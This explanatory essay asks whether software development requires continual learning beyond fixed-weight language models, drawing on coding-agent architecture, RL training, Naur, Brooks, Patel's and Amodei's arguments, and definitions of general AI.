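# Does software development require general problem solving and continual learning beyond pretrained language models?

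## How a coding agent is built and when it learns

A coding agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop with tools for reading, editing, running and testing code. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two examples. A user describes a problem in ordinary English, such as a bug, and the agent works through the project's files until it finds a fix or stops without one.

Human programmers get better at a particular job by doing it. Someone who has maintained a payroll system for a year knows which parts break and why the obvious repair failed last spring. The language model inside a coding agent usually has the same weights, the numbers set during training, at the end of the year as at the start. People disagree about how much this matters for software development and whether good notes and long prompts can make up for it.

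### Training and use

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights (or parameters). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of setting these weights. The model receives a stretch of text or code and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability of $p$, its error is $-\ln p$, which is about 2.3 when $p$ is 0.1 and about 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9. The training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the error, then moves on to more text. Pavlichenko (2026) reports in *Mellum2 Technical Report* that Mellum 2, a fairly small model with 12 billion weights, was pretrained on about 10.6 trillion tokens, with the share of code rising from 23% to 59% over three phases.

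Finishing a programming task takes more than predicting code, so developers next train the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that succeeded. Programming suits this method because a computer can check the work. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) points out that running code against unit tests (small automatic checks of single behaviours) gives a reliable signal at large scale.

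Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, describe one such run in detail. They took Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with a trillion weights, and gave it 1,700 tasks that experts had written, with eight attempts at each task. On tasks that change an existing project, the reward for an attempt was

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{all tests of existing behaviour pass}] \times \frac{\text{new requirements met}}{\text{new requirements in total}}.$$

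An attempt that met 3 of 12 requirements scored 0.25, but one that met all 12 and broke something that used to work scored zero. The training program compared each score with the others for the same task, using $(R_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$, and adjusted the weights to favour what the above-average attempts had done. Partial credit keeps hard tasks useful, because with pass-or-fail marking, a model that solves a task one time in ten gets the same mark on all eight attempts 43% of the time, which leaves no above-average attempts to favour. After one pass through the tasks, the model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of new features for existing projects, rose from 31.0% to 43.4%.

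So a model can learn from failed tests in a lasting way, but this learning took place in a training run, on tasks that people had prepared, before the model was deployed. At inference time, when the model is in use, it takes in and produces tokens without changing its weights. Developers freeze the weights at release, and as Goedecke writes in *What's so hard about continuous learning?*, models are "always exactly as capable as the first moment you use them". A coding agent whose model stays frozen throughout its deployment is a fixed-weight agent, and nearly all the well-known products are of this type.

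### One bug fix, step by step

Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a small working agent called Ark. The loop that turns the model into an agent takes 18 lines of Python. On each pass, the program assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which replies with the name of one tool and its inputs. The model can choose from five tools: list files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, or finish. The program runs the tool, records the output and starts the next pass. It stops when the model replies "finish" or when it reaches a limit on the number of passes. Everything built around the model, including the prompts, the tools and any stored notes, is the scaffolding, which many developers call the harness.

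Commercial agents follow the same pattern. In Codex, the loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Finding the right code is also part of the loop. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of agents' source code, lists eight agents, including Codex, that give the model ordinary search commands and let it choose where to look.

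The model works from its context window, which is the text it can take into account at once, including its own earlier output. The table follows a typical session from Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, in which Claude Code fixes a login bug. The figures are illustrative.

| Stage | What enters the context | Tokens added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | Standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions, details of the machine, lists of tools, project rules | 7,850 | 7,850 |
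| Request | One sentence describing the bug | 45 | 7,895 |
| Search and reading | Four files, one set of search results, two rules that apply to those files | 8,170 | 16,065 |
| Diagnosis and editing | An explanation of the bug, edits to two files, messages from a formatting tool | 2,020 | 18,085 |
| Testing | Test output and a closing summary | 1,600 | 19,685 |

In this example the tests pass on the first attempt. When tests fail, the error messages are added to the context so that the next edit can take them into account, and the tests run again. If the third attempt avoids the mistake in the second, this improvement is called in-context learning because it comes from material in the context window, with no change to the weights.

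Models are stateless, as Valente notes, so none of this text stays in the model between passes and the agent has to resend the relevant history with every request. Codex normally sends the whole conversation. Ark sends the four most recent steps in full, plus a short list of the files and searches so far.

The choice of what to send can matter a great deal. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) ran one model on the same 169 repair tasks under two setups, both with a window of only 20,480 tokens. The model solved 43 tasks when the full transcript accumulated until it no longer fitted and the run stopped. It solved 72 when the scaffolding shortened old tool results and stepped in after the model kept repeating a failed command. The setups differed in several ways, so we can't tell which one helped, and the gap nearly closed with a window of 262,144 tokens. Still, the result is a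 good reason to be careful with statements about what "the model" can or cannot do, because a benchmark score depends on both the model and its scaffolding.

### What the agent loses

Long jobs fill the context window. The session in the table is based on a limit of 200,000 tokens, though many Anthropic models now have a limit of 1 million. Near the limit, agents use compaction, which replaces the conversation with a much shorter summary so that they can continue working. In Claude Code, the summary keeps the user's requests, important code snippets and a list of pending work, but omits the full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning. The program then reloads the project's main rules from disk and rereads up to five recently modified files. Compaction can lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation and the agent's reasons for rejecting an approach it tried, unless the summary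 includes them.

More of the context is lost when a session ends. Claude Code saves a transcript on the user's machine, which the user can reopen, but according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, each new session starts with a fresh context window, without the earlier conversation. Ark likewise logs its exchanges with the model to a file but starts each run with an empty memory.

### Four places where knowledge can be held

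The quickest way to give a model new information is to put it in the context window. A user can paste in an unfamiliar manual, and the model can use it in its next reply. But the manual uses some of the window's limited space and is lost when the session ends.

People can give an agent lasting instructions in a file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which holds build commands, naming conventions and other project rules. The agent loads the file at the start of each session. Anthropic advises users to add a line when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, so the user has to notice the mistake and write the rule. The model receives the file as text in its context and may not follow it.

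Files that the agent writes are called agent memory. Claude Code saves notes on the user's preferences, corrections, ongoing work and where to find outside information. At the start of a session it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first, and it opens more detailed notes when a task seems to need them. Both kinds of file affect the model only if their contents enter the context window, so a note that the agent never opens has no effect.

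What a model learns in training is stored in its weights and affects every reply without being loaded into the context window. But weights are a poor place to store exact facts. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) reports that models recall specific facts from their weights less reliably than they read them from the context, and that they are more likely to make things up when they rely on the weights alone. Users also cannot open the weights and delete a mistaken line.

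*Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey by Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), divides an agent a little differently, into assets (notes, skills, tools), architecture (the scaffolding's control flow) and model parameters, any of which experience might change. The architecture is code in files, so it can be classified by whether a person or the agent wrote it. The survey's distinction between changing the program and changing the agent is more useful here. When Claude Code adds a test for the login bug, the project is better protected from then on, but the agent may approach its next bug exactly as it approached this one.

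### Continual learning and forgetting

Continual learning means improving through a sequence of experiences while keeping what one learned earlier. The definition leaves the mechanism open, so notes and changed weights can both qualify. Some writers use the term more narrowly. Goedecke reserves "continuous learning" for a model that updates its own weights, and compares an agent with notes to the man in the film *Memento*, who tattoos facts on his body because he can't form memories. On that usage a fixed-weight agent fails to learn by definition. The broader usage turns the matter into something one can measure, by comparing an agent's score on a task when it has access to its earlier experience with its score on the same task without it:

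$$\text{gain} = s_{\text{with experience}} - s_{\text{without experience}}.$$

If an agent solves 52% of a set of tasks with its notes and 47% without them, the gain is 5 percentage points. The two runs must otherwise match, since extra attempts or computing time could also raise the score, and Zhou and colleagues want the runs to use tasks that weren't used to produce the notes. A large memory file isn't by itself evidence of learning, because it may be full of wrong generalisations from a single unusual session.

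The "keeping" half of the definition is hard to meet by changing the weights, because the same weights serve many abilities. If training continues on one company's Python code alone, each step adjusts the weights to lower the error on that code, without accounting for any decline in the model's Java. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities through training on new material catastrophic forgetting. Developers can hold the weights closer to their old values or mix old material into the new, but a model held too firmly learns little. This is known as the stability–plasticity trade-off, where stability means retaining what was learned before and plasticity means being able to learn new things.

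Milder versions of the trade-off also occur outside the model's weights. Compaction makes room for new work by discarding detail about earlier work. An agent's index of notes has a fixed loading limit, so once the index reaches that limit, adding an entry keeps something else from being loaded. Unlike with weights, a person can inspect a text file and restore what is missing.

### Coding and software development

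Writing code to a specification, or coding, is only part of software development, and much of the argument over learning depends on which of the two people mean. Mehta and colleagues used coding tasks, in which the specification sets out edge cases, exact interfaces, output formats and what must stay unchanged, and hidden tests check the result. Such tasks can be difficult, and agents fail at them in ordinary ways. In one of Valente's tests, Ark renamed a function and updated the visible test but left another file using the old name, so the visible tests passed and the hidden ones failed.

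Software development includes work before and after the coding itself. In the login bug example, before the agent received its one-sentence request, somebody had gathered complaints from users, worked out that they shared a cause and judged the repair worth making. After the patch, a reviewer has to check whether it weakens security, and someone has to release it and watch for new errors. Three years later, a different programmer may need to redesign the login system without knowing why two lines must run in a particular order. Some of the relevant knowledge was never in the code. Anthropic's design for agent memory allows for this with a category of notes for deadlines and decisions that the agent cannot derive from the code or its history.

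New features can be a minor part of the work, even on a small project. Although Codex wrote almost all of Ark's code, Valente classed 37% of the project's 150 recorded changes as reorganising existing code, 32% as documentation, 13% as new features and 7% as bug fixes. The documentation figure is probably inflated because Ark is a teaching project, and one project isn't enough to show what proportions are typical.

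Even a long task can cover only part of software development. In SWE-Marathon, another benchmark that Mehta and colleagues used, agents have to build complete systems, some of which would take an expert an estimated 400 hours. An agent that succeeds has done a lot of coding, but someone else decided what to build, and nobody has to keep the system running afterwards.

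## The argument that software development requires learning on the job

No textbook will tell the programmer who inherits the login system why two of its lines have to run in a particular order. Somebody has to find out by reading, testing and asking around, and then remember the answer. Some people think most software development is like this, and conclude that a language model with fixed weights can't be a competent developer, however much code it saw in training. In steps:

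1. Software work keeps presenting tasks that depend on facts and methods absent from the training data.
2. Doing these tasks well requires acquiring knowledge or skill during the work and keeping it.
3. A pretrained model with fixed weights cannot do this.
4. So competent software development needs a system that learns new tasks at inference time.

This argument is a reconstruction from writers who were mostly discussing something else. Peter Naur, in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), and Fred Brooks, in the essay *No Silver Bullet* (1986), gave the best-known reasons for steps 1 and 2 long before large language models existed. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, comes closest to making the whole argument, but he applies it to office work in general and partly exempts software. Step 3 has the widest support. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* shares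 Goedecke's narrow usage, which makes step 3 true by definition. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends step 3 with an argument about what a model can pick up by imitation.

### A library that loses messages

Suppose a company's programs send each other messages through a private library whose code and documentation no model has seen in training. According to the documentation, the library retries any message that fails. One day the warehouse misses some orders. A developer investigates and finds that failed messages wait for their retry in a queue with room for 1,000. When the queue is full, the library discards any further failed messages without reporting an error.

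The fault appears only under load. The number of messages that need a place in the queue is

$$\text{messages waiting} = \text{failures per second} \times \text{seconds before a retry}.$$

Suppose the wait before a retry is 30 seconds. On a normal day, 10 messages fail each second, so 300 are waiting at any time and all of them fit in the queue. During a sale, 100 fail each second, so 3,000 would be waiting. The queue can handle only 1,000 every 30 seconds, so the library loses about two-thirds of the retries. A unit test that sends five messages passes every time, so it doesn't reveal the loss.

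The developer changes the library so that a full queue makes the sending program wait. A month later, her manager asks her to design a refund service that uses the same library, with a web page that must answer customers within two seconds. She realizes that her change could freeze this page during a sale. So she has the page save each refund to a database and a background program send the message.

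It's natural to say that she learned something in the first job that helped with the second, but "learned" covers several things here.

She remembered that the queue holds 1,000 messages and that a full queue now makes the sender wait. Anyone can learn this by reading that sentence. Facts like this also go out of date. If she had written down, on the day she found the fault, that the library drops retries under load, her repair would have made the note false. A colleague who trusted it might build a second retry system that pays some customers twice.

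She also became better at finding faults of this kind. Suppose she spent two days suspecting the database before she thought to slow down the receiving program and count the messages at both ends. Next time she will start by counting. This is a skill, as shown by her making fewer wrong guesses about a fault she hasn't seen before. She could write part of it down as a checklist, but a reader couldn't learn from the checklist when a small mismatch in the counts is worth worrying about.

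She may also have formed a new concept. If she used to think of sending a message as one event, she now distinguishes between the library accepting a message and the receiver acting on it. She can then ask questions about the refund service that would not have occurred to her before, such as what happens if the power fails between those two events.

A fixed-weight agent in her place would have different strengths. The distinction between accepted and delivered messages was the hard part for her, but the agent almost certainly has it from pretraining, because engineers have written about it for decades. The agent could also find the fault by reading the library's code and running a load test. A month later, though, it would start the refund service with none of that session in its context. It could recover the fact about the library, which was the easy part for her, by reading the repaired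 code. It would probably not recover the two days of wrong turns unless it or somebody else had made a note of them, so it might take them again.

Step 1 is plainly true of facts, since every company has private code and recent decisions, but it is less clearly true of methods. The developer mostly applied well-known methods to an unfamiliar library. Coming up with an idea that is new to everyone, not just to the person who has it, would be a much harder test for a pretrained model, but ordinary software work may not require many such ideas.

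### Naur and Brooks on what the code leaves out

Naur observes that people keep having to modify programs as the demands on those programs change. He concludes that the main aim of programming is for programmers to build a theory of how running the program solves the problem, rather than to produce the program itself. Naur uses "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory of how to do something can do it, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. In the example, the developer's theory of the library would include why the queue has a limit and which of its behaviours other programs rely on.

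The blog post *Theory of a program* quotes Naur's claim that a program dies when the team holding its theory breaks up. The program may go on producing useful results for years, and its death shows only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently.

Naur's best evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. One group had built it, and another took it over to add a modest extension to the language it compiled. The new group had the full documentation, including long discussions of the design, and could ask the original group for advice. Even so, several of its proposals ignored facilities the compiler already had, which the documentation discussed at length, and instead added patches that would have ruined the design. The original group saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

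This case is about as strong as support for step 2 gets, because the knowledge was written down and the new group still didn't have it. But it involves only a few human readers, and Naur offers only a small number of such cases. People skim and forget long design documents, so it's hard to tell from this case how well a reader would do if it could take in the compiler and its documentation together and reread them before every change.

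Naur thought that nobody could rebuild a program's theory from documentation alone, and he preferred to let a new team solve the problem afresh. But his account doesn't require anyone to remember the theory for months. A team that could rebuild it from the code every morning would be in full control of the program. Whether a fixed-weight agent can develop software in Naur's sense therefore depends on whether it can rebuild the theory well enough and efficiently enough at the start of each task.

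Brooks divided the difficulty of software into two parts. Accidental difficulty comes from the tools, such as awkward programming languages and slow machines. Essential difficulty comes from working out the concepts themselves: what the data are, how they relate, and what the program should do in every case. If a share $a$ of all effort is accidental, a tool that removes every bit of it speeds up the work by a factor of

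$$\frac{1}{1-a},$$

which is only 2 when $a$ is one half. A tenfold gain would need $a$ to be at least nine tenths, and Brooks doubted that it was anywhere near as high.

He also held that deciding exactly what to build is the hardest part, that clients usually can't say what they want until they have tried a version of it, and that much of a program's complexity comes from having to fit human institutions with arbitrary rules. This strongly supports step 1. Nobody could have put the refund service's requirements in a training set, because they didn't exist until someone asked how long a customer would wait. It supports step 2 less well, because Brooks's limit applies to tools that remove accidental difficulty, and a model that can work out data structures and edge cases is already doing some of the essential part. Even if requirements are hard to discover, whoever discovers them doesn't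 have to keep them in memory afterwards, because they can be written in a document.

### Patel's case from office work

Naur and Brooks wrote about people, but Patel made a similar argument about language models in June 2025, after spending more than a hundred hours trying to build tools for his podcast. He had asked models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten and complained that they did not improve. A human editor notices what the audience likes, thinks about failures and picks up small improvements, whereas a user of a model can do little except rewrite the prompt.

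To show why rewriting the prompt is a poor substitute, Patel imagines teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student tries once and leaves at the first mistake, and the teacher then writes instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. Patel thinks no student will ever play well from reading the instructions, however good they become. His argument applies to skills rather than to facts like the queue size in the messaging example, which a written note can convey.

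He grants that models improve within a session. After he has rewritten a few of a model's bad paragraphs, it starts to suggest good ones, but it loses what it learned when the session ends. He expected text summaries to be a brittle remedy except in software engineering, because so much of that work is text. Even there, he reported that Claude Code would often undo an optimisation they had worked hard on together, once compaction had removed the explanation for it.

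In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) extended his argument to the reinforcement learning environments that AI companies were paying heavily for, which teach models skills such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that if they won't, AI with human-like generality is not close, because people don't need to rehearse every piece of software in advance.

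Patel accepts that teaching every copy of a model to use a common tool, such as a browser, is more efficient than having each copy learn separately. But he argues that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company. His example is a biologist he met at a dinner, whose work included looking at slides and judging whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said that training a model for this would be easy. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and next week the biologist will have some other small task. In his view, building a training pipeline for each of them would not be worthwhile.

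The same calculation applies to the private messaging library. No company would commission 1,700 expert-written tasks, as Mehta and colleagues used, to teach a model the conventions of one library, and the library would have changed before training finished. This is a good reason to doubt that companies can train all the necessary knowledge into the weights beforehand. It doesn't show whether an agent could get the knowledge by reading.

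### Whether the conclusion follows

The fact that good developers learn a lot on the job doesn't show that developing software well requires it. People take months to learn a large codebase partly because they read slowly and can't reread it every morning. At 250 words a minute, reading a million words takes about 67 hours, or more than eight working days. A model with a large enough context window can take in the same amount at the start of a task. Learning on the job may therefore be how people make up for slow reading, a limit that models don't share.

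New material doesn't always require learning, either. A compiler can translate programs written after its release without learning anything from them. Language models can also handle new cases by applying general abilities. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave an example in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. When an early GPT model was given a list of house sizes and prices it had never seen, it would continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression.

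Much of the dispute comes from the word "keeping" in step 2. If it means keeping knowledge in the weights, step 3 is certainly true of a fixed-weight agent, but step 2 is doubtful, because the developer's repair, with a test and a comment beside it, preserves knowledge of the fault outside anybody's head. If it means having the knowledge available when it is next needed, step 2 is hard to deny, but step 3 is an empirical claim about how well code, notes and long contexts make that knowledge available. The argument only works if "keeping" means the same in both steps, and I can't find a meaning that makes both of them obvious.

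Step 4 is also weaker than it sounds. An agent that works out the library's behaviour during a session is already learning at inference time, so someone who thinks today's agents are good enough could accept the conclusion and keep that view. To rule out that view, a defender of the argument needs to show that developers rely on knowledge that nobody can write down, or that a reader can't recover from the writing in time to use it. Naur tries to show this with his compiler example, and Patel with his saxophone example.

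### Replies from Mowshowitz and Amodei

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, agrees that continual learning is unsolved, but he thinks Patel's troubles mostly come from putting too little work into the tools. If a few corrected paragraphs are enough to give a model Patel's style, Patel can save them and load them at the start of every session. To stop Claude Code from repeatedly undoing the optimisation, Mowshowitz suggests leaving a comment in the code that explains what the optimisation is for, as programmers already do. He says he doesn't know whether this works yet.

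A one-line comment would work perfectly for the messaging library, but it is hard to know which line to write. A developer makes hundreds of small decisions in a week, and it often becomes clear which of them needed explaining only after somebody has reversed one.

Mowshowitz isn't convinced by the saxophone analogy either, because a user can give a model hundreds of thousands of tokens of instructions, build new tools for it, and send in the same "student" in the same state as often as necessary. He says that with enough attempts, he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone essentially perfectly. Perhaps he could, but he would be the one learning from the failed attempts. That may be fine for a company that only wants the result, but it doesn't show that the system could manage without a person who learns.

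He argues more generally that businesses will rearrange work around what models can do, and that they have so far invested far less in preparing a model for a particular role than in training an employee. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI quoted in Transformer, goes further and expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. But the same article reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel about the size of the problem. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, says that solving it would require a system to gather its own training data from arbitrary new experiences, work out what problem it was facing, and learn the new material without overwriting the old.

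Two responses to Patel's June essay address software more directly. One AI researcher, in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, argued that coding agents at the time usually failed because they were confused or bad at acting independently, not because they couldn't learn on the job. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, gave even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028. He expected AI to become superhuman at coding first, then speed up the research that would produce such learning. If that order is possible, a system can be an excellent coder without learning on the job, though coding is only part of software development.

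Amodei objected most directly to step 2. He told Patel that he didn't think people would say the inability to learn on the job is what stops coding agents from doing everything end to end. He said the model's lack of a year's experience at the customer's company did not rank high among the complaints he saw about Claude Code. Amodei runs the company that sells Claude Code. Complaints also mostly concern work that customers already give to the model, so they may be weak evidence about the work that customers keep for themselves.

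Patel answered that coding is a special case, because the codebase acts as an external memory that few other jobs have. Amodei took this as a concession, arguing that if reading the codebase gives the model what a new employee needs six months to learn, the model has done that learning in its context window. He described in-context learning as similar to human learning on the job but "a little weaker and a little short term", and thought that, combined with broad training, it might be enough for most purposes. Anthropic was nonetheless working on continual learning, and he saw a good chance of solving it within one or two years.

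Amodei seems to have the stronger argument about software. Anyone who applies Patel's argument to programming has to deny that the codebase already contains what a newcomer must learn. Naur did deny this, so his view offers a better defense. For example, the code shows that a full queue makes the sender wait, but it may not show that the developer first considered returning an error and decided against it because two older programs ignore errors.

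Patel and Amodei also disagreed about what the job includes. When Patel mentioned the long memos Amodei writes about the company's direction, Amodei replied that these are part of running a company, not software engineering, though he counted design documents as engineering. Step 2 becomes stronger as "software development" is defined to include more of the surrounding decisions, because more of the work then depends on information that isn't in the codebase.

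### Patel's change of mind in November 2026

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. That December, he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But on 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he forecast that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

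Patel gives several reasons. After three months inside Anthropic, the evaluation group METR concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks at twice the previous year's pace, and that its use of AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work by August, up from under 1% in February. Progress in mathematics impressed Patel most. Models that could barely solve high school competition problems in 2024 had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems by the autumn of 2026.

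Patel concedes that this progress favours well-defined problems with checkable answers, and that there is little sign of models producing deep new questions. He thinks this matters less for AI research than for mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, and a proof is often valuable for the ideas it introduces. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, and it can measure both. A system that tries an enormous number of ideas and combines results from neighbouring fields could therefore make a lot of progress without much theory.

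Eleven months earlier, in December 2025, he had found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's basic learning abilities could discover how to give machines those abilities. He now expects more or less that to happen.

On 24 November, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeated that missing learning abilities make current models less productive, and called it totally wrong to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He described GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence: "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor." He has changed his forecast, though, and no longer assumes that AI must learn like a person before it can automate AI research. He now thinks automated research will come first and produce that kind of learning.

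Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many of that month's shorter forecasts looked like people catching up with evidence they should have acted on months earlier, though he also worried that some were overreacting. A similar criticism could apply to Patel's old assumption, since it was always possible for a system to be very good at checkable work and still be unable to learn a job the way an employee does.

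Patel now says that models do well-scoped coding at or above human level, and that such coding is only a small part of the work in information technology. Finding out why the library loses messages is well-scoped, because anyone can check the answer by counting the messages sent and received. Designing the refund service is less well-scoped, because somebody first has to find out how long customers will wait, what the finance department will accept, and which older programs people are afraid to change.

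## General AI defined as learning new tasks without further pretraining

Whoever designs the refund service has to learn things that nobody could have put in a training set. Some people think "general" should refer to this ability, and define a general AI as a system that can learn new tasks without further pretraining. A model could pass every professional exam and still fail this definition if it gained no new abilities during use.

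Read literally, the definition allows reinforcement learning, which isn't pretraining, so the model that Mehta and colleagues trained also improved "without further pretraining". Defenders presumably mean that the system must learn while in use, from the instructions, examples and failures it encounters, without its developers training it any further.

### What the definition leaves open

Even the stricter version doesn't specify how new a task must be. The refund service, for example, combined an unfamiliar library with well-known methods. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives a precise rule for its puzzle games. Two games are too similar if a single program can solve both and is at most half as long as two separate solvers combined. If the separate solvers take 300 lines each, a joint solver of 300 lines or fewer means the second game isn't new enough. It's hard to see how anyone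 could apply this rule to designing a refund service, because nobody can write out the shortest program for that task.

The definition also doesn't limit how much experience a system can use to learn a task. AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind, reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II by imitating human games and then playing against versions of itself for, by one estimate, 60,000 years of game time. A professional who had played for two-thirds of every day since birth would have about 23 years of practice by the age of 35, so AlphaStar used more than 2,500 times as much. People who think skills that stay fixed after training don't amount to general intelligence rely mainly on this gap. In their view, having a skill includes adjusting when an opponent tries something strange. Some top players suspected that AlphaStar's win rate stopped rising because the same few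 hundred opponents played it repeatedly and learned its weaknesses, while its weights didn't change.

Nor is it clear how long the learning must last, or whether notes outside the weights count. One condition can hold most of these choices. Let $s_t(n,d)$ be a system's score on task $t$ after $n$ hours of experience with the task and then a gap of $d$ days, and let $q$ be the pass mark. The system has learned the task if

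$$s_t(0,0) < q \quad \text{and} \quad s_t(n,d) \ge q.$$

With $d=0$, a fixed-weight agent can pass by working out an unfamiliar library in one session. With $d=30$ and a fresh session, it needs its notes or enough time during the test to work out the library again. The definition doesn't specify $n$, $d$, $q$ or the set of tasks, so someone can usually choose these to include or exclude language models.

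Under the first half of the condition, the more a model knows from pretraining, the fewer tasks remain on which it could show learning, so testers have to find tasks that the model can't do yet.

### Older definitions based on learning

In the introduction to their book *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin loosely describe AGI as AI that has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. The ability to learn new problems nearly matches the definition used here, but their description also requires breadth and independence. They give no thresholds and admit that "general intelligence" is not fully well defined.

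François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC tests, deals with experience directly. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. For each task, the core of his measure is a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is roughly how far the situations in the test differ from those the system has practised. If two systems with the same built-in knowledge reach the same strength at chess, one after 5,000 games and the other after 40 million, the first scores much higher. A chess program with a hand-written strategy also scores badly, because its skill was built in.

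Unlike the yes-or-no definition, Chollet's measure gives degrees of intelligence. Mellum 2 was pretrained on about 10.6 trillion tokens. If all of that counts as experience, which the measure divides by, even a model that masters a private library from one reading gets a low score. A human developer also brings decades of experience to the library, but that experience includes far fewer than trillions of words.

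Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), tried to cover every environment that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action based on everything that has happened so far. Each $\mu$ is an environment, which returns observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can't exceed 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the environment, so the factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments more weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million. The sum, $\Upsilon$ (upsilon),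 is the agent's universal intelligence. Nobody can compute it exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for an environment.

An agent in this scheme doesn't know which environment it is in, so to do well across many environments it has to learn from experience. But its score depends only on reward, so an agent that happened to start with the best strategy for some environment would score at least as well there as one that had to discover it.

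The rule $\pi$ also never changes, but its choices depend on the history so far, much as a fixed-weight model's replies depend on its context window. So on Legg and Hutter's account, fixed weights don't prevent a system from learning. A language model can use only the history that fits in its context window, though, and may use even that badly.

Seth Herd, who spent more than two decades studying how brains carry out complex thought, proposed a longer list of requirements. *Real AGI* defines the term as "Reasoning, Reflective Entities with Autonomy and Learning", where learning means learning continuously from ongoing experience. Herd counts at least four kinds of such learning in people and pairs each with something in a language model agent:

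| Human learning | Counterpart in a language model agent |
|---|---|
| Working memory | The context window |
| Knowledge and habits | Updates to the weights from experience |
| Memory of particular episodes | Saved text that the agent searches later |
| Learning from reward | Reinforcement learning during deployment |

Herd estimated that the agents of 2024 had "one and a fraction" of the four, and expected developers to add the others fairly easily. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the connections between these parts would also have to be learned, and that this would be a bottleneck. Herd's list is useful because it separates abilities that a single yes or no about "learning" would lump together. Herd wavered on whether the first row counts as learning, writing in a draft that accumulating context "isn't quite learning".

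### Learning without generality

A system can learn continually and still be very narrow. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with a separate network for each game. Suppose the chess network never stopped training, and it adjusted its weights after every game and replayed old games to keep what it had learned. It would meet the definition of continual learning from the start of this report, but it couldn't write code.

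Whether the chess player would also be learning new tasks depends on what counts as one task. It learns new tasks all the time if every unfamiliar opening is a new task, but it has learned only one if all of chess is a single task. A definition of general AI therefore needs a requirement about the range of tasks as well as about learning.

A language model with fixed weights, by contrast, can discuss contract law, fix a Python program and plan a meal, but it starts every session with the same abilities. "General" ordinarily refers to breadth, so calling the model "not general" because it doesn't learn stretches the word's meaning. Defenders of this definition could reply that breadth acquired in advance always has limits, and that only a system able to learn can go beyond them.

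### Definitions based on ability

Other definitions depend on what a system can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. In *Levels of AGI* (2024), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues sort systems by performance and generality. Their performance levels are emerging (about as good as an unskilled person), competent (at least the median skilled adult), expert (the 90th percentile), virtuoso (the 99th) and superhuman. They placed the chatbots of 2023 in the lowest general level, "emerging AGI", and AlphaZero among superhuman narrow systems. The general category covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, and learning new skills is only one of them.

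Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took ten areas of ability from a standard psychological model of human cognition and weighted them equally. The areas include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory and long-term memory storage. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 57%.

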